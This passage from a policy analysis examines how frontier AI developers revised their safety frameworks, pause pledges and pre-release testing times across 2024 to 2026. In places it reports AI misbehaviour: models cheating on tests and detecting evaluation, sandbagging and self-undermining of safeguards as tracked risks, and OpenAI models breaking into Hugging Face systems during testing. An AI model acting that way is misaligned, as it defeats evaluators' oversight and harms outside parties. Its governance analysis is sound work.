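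In its first framework, published in February 2025, Meta said it would not release a model that could provide significant help towards a catastrophe. The April 2026 replacement changed the instruction for these "high" risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which Meta disclosed in its changelog. The change is smaller than the wording suggests, because the old framework already instructed staff to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and the new one requires strong additional evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack before Meta deploys the model externally. Zhu coded this as a mixed change, which counts as a weakening under the study's rule.

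Over the whole revision, Meta strengthened 13 commitments, weakened 11 and added 57. The new framework covers loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system, as well as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It also describes in more detail how dangerous events might unfold.

Another edit came much closer to the policy turn. By 28 March 2025, Meta had replaced the file containing its first framework without changing the version number or publishing an explanation. The original covered models that match or exceed the abilities of the most capable existing models. Meta deleted a few words, and the framework then covered only models that exceed those abilities. The timing fits the government-pressure explanation, but it fits commercial motives just as well, because Meta was weeks away from releasing its Llama 4 models.

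xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a final version in August. According to Stelling and colleagues, the draft promised that outside red teams would test the company's safeguards. In the final version, xAI said only that it "may" give outside red teams or government agencies fuller versions of its publications. The draft had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, and here too the final version used "may". These are clear weakenings, and they affect outside testing and cooperation with government, where one would expect federal pressure to have mattered. But xAI had written both versions after Trump took office. The comparison can show that xAI's promises weakened during 2025, but not that they had been stronger under Biden.

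### Pause commitments

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* examined what had happened to pause commitments like the one made at Seoul. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas, from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The five American developers received the following grades.

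| Developer | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Grade for safety framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- |
| xAI | F | D | D |

OpenAI's decline is uncertain because the index lists the company's overall grade as C in the main table and C+ in the text. xAI's framework grade is based on the August 2025 version, although the company had issued another that December. Zhu found three changes in the December version that strengthened the framework and one that weakened it.

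The index concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still received the highest grade for its framework, which reviewers considered the most detailed. A company that promised more than its rivals can withdraw some of its promises and still have a stronger framework than theirs.

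Four leading developers moved in the same direction, which suggests a shared cause, but the dates do not clearly point to the policy turn. Anthropic had already softened its pause commitment in October 2024, as Zhu's tracing shows, and went further in February 2026. OpenAI published its revised framework in April 2025, Google DeepMind in September 2025 and Meta in April 2026. Changes spread over eighteen months are consistent with companies watching and following one another. They could also be a slow response to the absence of federal rules, but that cannot explain Anthropic's October 2024 change, which came before the policy turn.

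### Did weaker wording mean weaker policy?

Stelling and colleagues give two reasons why these changes may not be evidence of declining safety. Some of the original commitments may have been badly set, in which case loosening them was a correction. Other changes may have affected only what the company says in public, while its internal practice stayed the same or became stricter.

Some of the commitments that companies changed may have been badly set. Under xAI's framework in December 2025, a model was acceptable to deploy if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. Six months later, the company replaced this number with a general statement about acceptable risk. Zhu counts that as a weakening, although a limit that allows a model to be dishonest almost half the time probably offered little protection. Naver had aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter,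 or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. It now evaluates them before and after launch, using criteria tied to how people will use them, which may well be more sensible.

Such corrections probably don't explain most of the changes. Developers who were learning from experience should also have made many rules stricter, but they weakened existing commitments three times as often as they strengthened them. Zhu also found that developers repeatedly removed numbers from the thresholds they revised. A company can correct a wrong number by choosing a better one, but removing it makes it harder for anyone to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

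The objection about public wording is harder to answer because outsiders cannot see internal practice. Stelling and colleagues point out that a framework can serve both as a guide for a company's staff and as a promise to the public. The guide may need flexible language, since nobody yet knows which safety measures work best, but the promise needs terms that outsiders can check. Changing "will" to "may" could therefore weaken the promise without making the framework less useful to staff. Developers can reduce the doubt by publishing their reasons, as Anthropic did at length in 2026, but even a full explanation does not reveal what happens inside the company.

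California's 2025 law is another possible reason the latest revisions promise less. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A vague commitment is harder to break than a precise one, so a company facing such fines has an incentive to write "may" where it once wrote "will". Some of the weaker wording of 2026 could therefore be a response to the state law, even if the loss of federal pressure had encouraged weaker wording in 2025.

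## OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, twelve weeks after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The new version dropped or softened several promises about outside scrutiny and added a clause that ties OpenAI's safeguards partly to those of its rivals. The timing is consistent with the policy turn having influenced the revision, but Anthropic had adopted a similar clause in October 2024, before the turn, and no public document appears to link the revision to it.

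### The two versions

OpenAI (2023) issued the first version, which it called a beta, on 18 December 2023. The company described it as a "living document" and as one way of keeping its promises to the White House from that July. Its replacement, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

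| Provision | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levels | Low, medium, high and critical risk | High and critical capability |
| Risks with thresholds | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Release | Only if the risk after safeguards is medium or lower | High-capability models need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
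| Further development | Only if the risk after safeguards is high or lower | Halt at critical capability until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Internal reports | Monthly report to leadership and the board | Capabilities Report for each covered model, plus a Safeguards Report for dangerous ones |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outside evaluation if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it |
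| Government access to models | OpenAI will continue to enable it | No general promise |
| Safety drills | At least once a year, as a recommendation | Deprioritised |
| Rivals' conduct | No provision | Competitor clause |

OpenAI said it cut the four levels to two because the low and medium levels "were not operationally involved" in its work. Neither level had stopped a release, but outsiders could learn from them roughly how dangerous each model was. For example, OpenAI had rated its o1 model "medium" for chemical and biological weapons. Under version 2, it need only say that such a model falls below High. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regretted losing this scale.

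The safety drills were rehearsals for fast-moving emergencies, partly meant to test how staff would respond under business pressure. OpenAI said it would rely instead on continuous red-teaming, which tests whether the safeguards work rather than whether the people in charge would react well.

### A new test for release

Under the beta version of the framework, OpenAI ran the same dangerous-capability tests on a model twice, first without its safeguards and then with them. It could release the model only if the second result was medium or lower.

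Version 2 replaces the second round of tests with a judgement about the safeguards. Staff compile the results of automated tests in a Capabilities Report. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then decides whether the model has reached a High threshold. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm and the safeguards against each, gives evidence that the safeguards work, and estimates the remaining risk. The group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

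OpenAI called the old method "flawed", and a forum post titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains why. A model with safeguards usually refuses a dangerous request that a tester puts plainly, so it scores well, but users can still get past the refusals with jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat them. The change is plausibly a case of a company learning from experience. The drawback is that "sufficiently minimize" has no number or defined level, so according to the post, nobody can tell how much assurance would be enough.

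The revision changed OpenAI's rule for releasing high-risk models less than Fortune's coverage suggested. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously ruled out anything above medium. But the framework's earlier beta version also allowed OpenAI to release a model with high-risk abilities once safeguards had reduced the risk to medium. Mowshowitz called the new rule a "rather large retreat" in OpenAI's commitments but "not a functional change".

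A harsher academic critique has a similar problem in that it covers only version 2, so it cannot show that OpenAI's policy became weaker. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) graded the text by whether it demands, requests, encourages or merely allows each safety practice. The paper found no demands, partly because the chief executive can reject the advisory group's recommendations or act without consulting it. That is a serious weakness in version 2, but the beta gave the chief executive the same power in almost the same words.

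The revision tightened some thresholds and loosened others. In the beta, a model reached the critical level for cyberattacks if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". In version 2, it only has to do so in many well-defended critical systems, so the strictest rules apply sooner. For AI research, the critical level used to include any model that could do such research fully autonomously. Version 2 requires a superhuman AI researcher, or progress at five times the 2024 pace sustained for several months. Version 2 also has no threshold for a model's ability to survive and copy itself with little human help, which the beta treated as critical.

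### Persuasion and nuclear weapons

Under Version 2, OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm meets five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy. OpenAI credited Meta's framework with helping to inspire this list.

Nuclear and radiological weapons became a "research category", meaning that OpenAI studies the risk but sets no threshold for it. The company argued that outsiders cannot study nuclear weapons properly without classified information, and that anyone building one would still need fissile material and special equipment. It promised to consult US national security officials about these risks. Other research categories include sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests, and attempts by a model to undermine its own safeguards. OpenAI therefore explicitly addressed more risks than before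 but set thresholds for fewer of them.

The revision removed persuasion from the framework. The beta had covered models that could sway elections or convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it would handle persuasion risks through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse. These measures mostly work after release, whereas the beta had called for tests beforehand.

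Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". An anonymous AI safety researcher defended it, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and a vaguer danger than a biological or cyber attack. Mowshowitz replied that persuasion may be impossible to reverse once it has begun, because the people who could stop it may be among those persuaded.

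The Trump administration might have influenced this decision. Tests for persuasion touch on propaganda and elections, and the administration was quick to describe safety rules as censorship. But at about the same time, the EU's draft code of practice for AI developers made testing for disinformation risks voluntary, which worried some members of the European Parliament. The EU was writing rules under its own AI law, which suggests that doubts about such tests were not confined to companies trying to please Trump. This evidence is weak, because American officials were also pressing Europe to regulate less. OpenAI (2026) later covered "harmful manipulation" in a separate document written to meet Californian and European requirements.

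### What the changelog left out

OpenAI listed twelve key changes at the end of version 2. Zhu found that this list fully identified 18 of the 42 material changes, and Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on it.

One omission is footnote 6, which concerns models OpenAI makes from an existing model. It might distil a model (train a smaller one to imitate it), fine-tune it (train it further on selected material) or quantise it (store its numbers less precisely so that it needs less computing power). If the original was below the High thresholds, the new model will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly.

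This is sensible for most distilled and quantised models, because they rarely outperform the original. Fine-tuning is more worrying because, as OpenAI noted in the beta, it may bring out dangerous abilities in a particular area. The exception for significant increases helps only if someone notices the increase, and without new tests they might not.

OpenAI also changed how it would test its main models. The beta promised tests on versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, to see the worst a model could do. Version 2 still calls for testing a model that rarely refuses, but mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do when users will be able to download the model's weights. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

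The changelog also doesn't mention the promises of independent audits and government access. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI had ignored both the audit promise and the promise to test fine-tuned versions, and calls the new wording on outside review "weaker but more honest". If that is right, version 2 partly brought the text into line with what OpenAI was already doing while Biden was president.

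Of all the changes, OpenAI's removal of its promise of government access best fits the government-pressure explanation, because federal officials had asked for that access. But the government's voluntary testing agreements, which provided this access, remained in place after the policy turn.

### The competitor clause

Section 4.3 of version 2 applies if another developer creates or releases a model with High or Critical capability and does not protect it with safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on three conditions:

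- It judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to prove it.

The reasoning is that once a dangerous model is freely available, extra safeguards on a similar one may protect nobody. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains why a company could easily get this wrong. The company would have to establish that the rival's model is as capable as it seems, which is difficult even for a company's own models. It would also have to know that the rival's safeguards are weaker, although companies keep some safeguards confidential.

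Even with perfect information, risk might rise. A terrorist may use the best-known model because they don't know which is the most dangerous, or may combine two models with different strengths. Accidents become more common as more people use poorly protected models. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could roughly double the danger. Small reductions in safeguards at several companies might also add up to a large one, even if each is reasonable in isolation.

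Defenders saw merit in the conditions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the clause "good", mainly because OpenAI promised to stay ahead of the rival and to share evidence, although its author did not trust OpenAI to stay ahead. Mowshowitz liked the duty to announce a reduction, which would expose the other company's recklessness. He wanted a trusted third party to compare the safeguards, since otherwise each company could call the other reckless.

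OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause by early December 2026. Because it promised to announce any use, it has probably not formally invoked the clause. But rivals' conduct can also affect ordinary release decisions. Under section 4.2, when the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI is not required to acknowledge this publicly, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence its standards without anyone outside the company knowing.

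### Similar passages at other developers

Williams and colleagues found passages in six developers' frameworks that explicitly or implicitly compare a model's risk with that of competitors' models.

| Developer | Date | What the passage says |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | It might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and only in consultation with governments |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | It might lower its required safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones |
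| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Whether it adopts its safety protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta | February 2025 | Its thresholds depend on whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what its model adds to existing tools, including models with downloadable weights |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what its model adds to public research and existing tools |
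| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may lower its safeguards under the conditions above |

Only Anthropic's October 2024 passage and OpenAI's are clearly competitor clauses. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon described measuring risk relative to existing tools, which might or might not include a rival's model. Google DeepMind's February sentence was closer to a competitor clause but vaguer. In September 2025 the company removed it and said it might relax security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker protection. The February sentence was therefore a forerunner of the provision on competitors that Stelling and colleagues noticed in the September revision.

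The Anthropic passage took effect on 15 October 2024, three weeks before the election. The idea of lowering safeguards in response to a rival therefore predates the policy turn. Anthropic also promised to press the US government to regulate if it ever lowered its safeguards for this reason, so it evidently still thought federal regulation was possible.

OpenAI's conditions were in some ways stricter than Anthropic's. Anthropic did not promise to stay more protective than its rival, and it could invoke its clause when the rival was only on track to cross a threshold. If the policy turn had made such clauses more permissive, one would expect OpenAI's later clause to be looser. But with only two companies to compare, the difference may reflect how each preferred to write its policy.

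OpenAI had read Anthropic's policy, since it said in a footnote that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports paralleled Anthropic's updated framework. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required similar reports before the company could decide to release a powerful model. The policy OpenAI borrowed from also contained a competitor clause, though OpenAI did not credit Anthropic with that idea.

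Anthropic later gave rivals' conduct a larger role in its own policy. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February 2026, has an appendix on competitors. In the appendix as of July 2026, Anthropic promised to delay a highly capable model if the company was clearly ahead of its competitors and could not yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. If all relevant competitors had strong safety measures, it promised to match them, delaying if necessary. Neither promise applied in a close race against a rival without strong safety measures, although Anthropic said it would still strongly consider pausing.

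### What drove the revision

OpenAI gave four reasons for the update, none of which was federal policy. Its models were close to being able to cause severe harm, so it needed to plan real safeguards. It was releasing models more often and needed faster tests. More companies were building frontier models, which made it important to share its thinking. OpenAI and the wider field had also learned from a year of research and use.

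The company's account is partly convincing. The new release test fixes a fault in the old one, and the framework now covers powerful AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally. For high-capability cyber models, it also requires safeguards against the model itself misbehaving during large-scale internal use. But OpenAI named no lesson that explains why it dropped the promise of government access or added footnote 6. Learning alone also doesn't easily explain why almost every changed commitment in Zhu's count became weaker.

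Competition explains more of the changes. The clause refers directly to rivals, and OpenAI needed faster testing because it was releasing models faster. It published version 2 just before releasing o3, its new leading model. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the update also came soon after reports that OpenAI had cut its testing time. These facts suggest that OpenAI was arranging its safety work around frequent launches, though they do not show what its executives were thinking.

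Critics at the time also blamed competition. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that "competitive pressure—not safety" governed the company's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that the race to the bottom was speeding up. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed OpenAI's openness but worried that companies were downgrading risks just as their models came close to posing them. She also pointed to models released without the promised documentation, which OpenAI did with GPT-4.1 that same week. None of the critics quoted in the article blamed the change in federal policy.

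OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan in March 2025, a month before it published version 2, but the timing does not connect its lobbying with its safety framework. The closest textual evidence of a connection is that version 2 does not mention OpenAI's promises to the White House, which the company had presented the framework as a way of keeping in 2023. One would expect this omission if the framework had partly served to satisfy the Biden administration, but also from any company rewriting a document sixteen months later, after the officials who had received the promises had left office.

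## How long models were tested before release

Four days before OpenAI published its revised framework, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the testing of new models from months to days. Cuts caused by the policy turn should date from around January 2025, but the largest reported one came earlier. According to press reports, OpenAI cut the final tests of GPT-4o to about a week in May 2024, while Biden was president and the federal reporting duty was in force. In 2025, one leading outside tester had more time with most of OpenAI's new models than it had in autumn 2024. Testers of Anthropic's models usually had about a week, but there is no figure from before the policy turn to compare with that.

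### From GPT-4 to GPT-4o

OpenAI spent about six months preparing GPT-4 for its release in March 2023, and later complaints about rushed testing usually treat that period as the standard. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, testers had up to six months with the model and found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. A one-week test would probably have missed them.

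But OpenAI spent only part of the six months testing. Fortune (2023) described the period as "fine tuning for safety and ease-of-use", so the company was also improving the model. It had never released a model this capable, and its staff had to work out what to test for as they went.

Long outside testing did not become standard practice after GPT-4, so the 2025 policy turn could not have ended such a practice. METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI models could do dangerous things on their own, examined GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. It then seems to have had no special access to new models for some time, according to the 2024 forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. The post also found little sign that other outside evaluators had early access.

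OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that the company had compressed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. Staff had sent invitations to the launch party before the safety team ran the tests. Windows Central repeated one source's remark: "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

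In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They allege that the company compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event. Seven more lawsuits made a similar claim that November. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. The claim about testing may rest partly on the earlier press reports, so it should not count as separate confirmation unless evidence from inside the company comes out in court. The hurried tests concerned dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, so more time might not have revealed how the model would talk to a suicidal teenager.

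*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, quotes OpenAI's statement that outside red-teamers had successive versions of GPT-4o from early March until late June, starting about ten weeks before launch. Both this and the one-week figure can be true, since the one week covers only the last round of tests and the ten weeks cover a longer, looser effort by outsiders.

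### The Financial Times investigation

A newspaper investigation published on 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate its latest models, and that the tests had become less thorough, with fewer resources for reducing the risks the tests found. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week.

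A person involved in testing o3 said OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less. "But because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster," the person said, calling this reckless. Another source, who knew about the GPT-4 tests, said the company was "just not prioritising public safety at all".

The sources also had two technical complaints. One was that OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for misuse, but had done so only for older, less capable models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites the o3-mini safety report, which includes results from such a test for GPT-4o but not for any newer model.

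The other complaint was about testing checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Testers who examine a checkpoint may miss abilities the model gains later. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it bad practice to release a model based on such tests.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. It said automation had made its tests faster, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said there was no agreed standard for the fine-tuned versions, and that it followed best practice and described its methods openly.

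According to The Decoder, the sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo came closest to a political explanation. He said the companies were "all in a rush" and pointed out that no law made them tell the public what their models could do, though no such law had existed in 2023 either.

Eight sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and some had worked on the tests. But METR had about three weeks with o3, not "just days." It still complained of having had "a relatively short time" and said that more effort would probably have drawn better performance out of the model, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported. The investigation also compared a 2023 model with a 2025 one, so it can show that testing time fell but not when in that period it fell.

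### The figures model by model

Working out when the fall happened requires figures for the models in between. Most of those in the table come from miclchen, who gathered them from developers' and evaluators' reports with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and then spot-checked them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) supplies the figure for Claude Sonnet 4. The figures for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which records the longest time any single outside tester had.

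Developers and testers have published fewer testing durations for the models of summer 2026. OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its launch announcement, and released the model to the public on 9 July, according to Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed*. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the development and release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, over several weeks to strengthen and test its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the release date as 3 September. METR also tested Claude Opus 5.5 but gives no duration for the evaluation in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

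In the table, "UK" stands for the British government's AI Security Institute, "Apollo" for Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and "SecureBio" for a group that works on biological risks. An empty cell means the sources give no duration.

| Model | Release | Developer's own testing | Outside testers' access | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About six months, including safety training | Up to six months (reported) | Fortune; Windows Central |
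| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | | "A number of weeks" | miclchen |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | About a week for the final tests (reported) | About ten weeks, on successive versions | Washington Post; miclchen |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | | METR: 6 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | | METR: about a week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | | METR: 7 days | miclchen |
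| o3 | 16 April 2025 | "Just days" (reported) | METR: about three weeks; some others less than a week (reported) | miclchen; City AM |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | | One week | *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | | Longest: three to five weeks | Future of Life Institute |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | | Longest: more than five weeks | Future of Life Institute |
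| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | | METR: three weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | | UK: a week at most; Apollo: less than a week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | | METR: two weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | | UK: 8 days; CAISI: one week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | | UK: 3 working days; CAISI: one week | miclchen |
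| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | | SecureBio: 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | "Multiple weeks" | | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Several weeks of extra work on safeguards | | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | | | METR |

OpenAI's system card for o3 gives the length of METR's work as 15 days, while METR gives it as three weeks. The figures would match if OpenAI was counting working days.

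Nearly all of these periods are shorter than the minimum of 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, published in July 2025, describes as appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. METR first got access to GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before its release, though the evaluation itself took three weeks. For models released since the start of 2025, only Google and xAI may have given a tester clearly more than 20 business days. Both companies reported their figures in a survey without naming the testers, so outsiders cannot check them. Other testers of the same models may have had much less time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise found that outsiders rarely get access more than a few weeks before a launch.

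### Why the figures are hard to compare

Outsiders do only part of the testing a model gets. A developer's staff can test a model throughout its training, and hardly any company publishes how long they spend on it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished testing GPT-5 only after the company had started using it widely in-house. METR's three weeks of access is therefore weak evidence of how long OpenAI's own staff had been testing the model.

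The stated periods can also overstate the time a tester could use. METR published a day-by-day account of its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It got an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and a newer one on the 7th, and learned on the 11th that the newer one was final. On the 12th, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on the 14th, and the main results in the published version date from after the warning. METR therefore had about two days of testing it could fully rely on for the preliminary report.

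A shorter test may be reasonable when a model differs little from one that testers already know. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement" on GPT-5, which it had examined three months earlier. OpenAI was also releasing models more often by then, so the time spent on each model understates METR's total testing, which came to about nine weeks across four evaluations of OpenAI models in 2025. These points are less reassuring when a model turns out to be a big step forward, because the developer may not know this until the tests are done.

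Automation is harder to assess. OpenAI's defence is plausible for tests with clear right answers, because software can run thousands of questions in the time an expert needs for a few. But people still have to interpret the results, which is harder with newer models because they have cheated on tests and detected when they were being tested.

METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if the model's cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. Apollo also had trouble assessing Claude Opus 4.6. It received a first checkpoint twelve days before launch, expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time, and decided not to give a formal assessment.

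OpenAI also gave METR deeper access to its models after the policy turn, which a count of testing days doesn't capture. For GPT-5, METR could use an AI system to review the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained the model. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR called the evaluation "a big step forward." For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also gave METR a version without the usual safety restrictions and told it about incidents inside the company. A week of such access may reveal more than a month of asking a model questions through an ordinary connection.

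A few days is not enough time to test a frontier model. Even with one to three weeks, outside testers can often find only obvious weaknesses, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. In September 2024, four months before Trump took office, METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the o1 models' capabilities in the time it had with them.

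By 2026 some evaluators doubted that the weeks before launch were the right period to measure. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argued that a dangerous model would already do harm during training or internal tests, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, and later restricted internal use of Astra before making it widely available to staff. A developer that moves its safety work earlier might give outsiders less time to test before launch and still be more careful.

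### Before or after January 2025?

The sharpest fall in testing time on public record, from about six months for GPT-4 to about a week for the final tests of GPT-4o, happened entirely under Biden and was complete almost six months before Trump won the election. By then, OpenAI had made its promises to the White House, and the Commerce Department had sent out its mandatory survey in January 2024. So federal pressure at its peak did not stop a leading developer from rushing its tests. The date of the fall is much more certain than its size, because the six months included safety training and the week did not include the red-teamers' earlier work.

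METR's evaluations of OpenAI's models come closest to a consistent series, since the tester and the developer stay the same. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It then had about three weeks each with o3 and GPT-5, and two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These periods became longer, whereas they should have become shorter if OpenAI had begun to neglect outside testing because federal pressure had eased. However, five evaluations are too few to establish a trend, and METR may have got better terms than other testers because its reputation was growing.

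The number of METR's evaluations supports the same conclusion. METR lists five reports produced in partnership with developers on models released before the inauguration and seven on models released after it, even though the earlier period was slightly longer. Not all of this work took place before release. For example, METR published its GPT-4o report almost three months after the model's launch.

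It is unclear whether testing periods for Anthropic's models became shorter after the 2025 policy turn. The American and British institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024, but neither the table's sources nor the institutes' basic announcements give a duration to use as a baseline. The British institute had at most a week with Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. That looks like a decline late in the period, but CAISI had a week with each Opus model, so the change may reflect only the British institute's arrangements.

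The policy turn could still have had an effect that these figures don't show. OpenAI might have lengthened its own tests more after the embarrassment over GPT-4o if it had still expected regulation. In April 2025, the Financial Times' sources described a decline that seemed recent to them, and they knew about internal tests that no table covers. Their account is consistent with a second, smaller cut after the turn, but they gave no dates that would distinguish it from the 2024 cut.

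In July 2026, some testers told Axios that their testing time had shrunk further, from weeks to days. They also had to share usage-capped connections to the models, and larger tests were becoming too expensive to run. Weaker federal pressure does not easily explain these limits, because a month earlier the government had introduced a voluntary scheme with its own 30-day access period. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the voluntary basis of outside testing, which means that evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies they examine. Testing agreements under Biden were also voluntary.

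## When safety reports were published

OpenAI and Google published several system cards late or not at all in the first three months after the policy turn. That timing fits the explanation that reduced government pressure led to looser practices. But the two longest delays were for models launched before Trump took office, and OpenAI published other cards on release day during 2025 even though federal pressure had not returned.

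### What the companies had promised

The companies told the White House in 2023 that their public reports would cover safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities where it was responsible to publish them, and the results of adversarial testing. They set no deadline, so a company could publish a report months after releasing a model without clearly breaking its promise. It could also publish no report for a model it judged to be below the industry's frontier, because the promise did not cover such models.

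At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies promised to be open about how they assessed risks. In paragraph VIII of the commitments, they agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments were involved in those assessments. The commitments set no date for reports on individual models.

### From release to card

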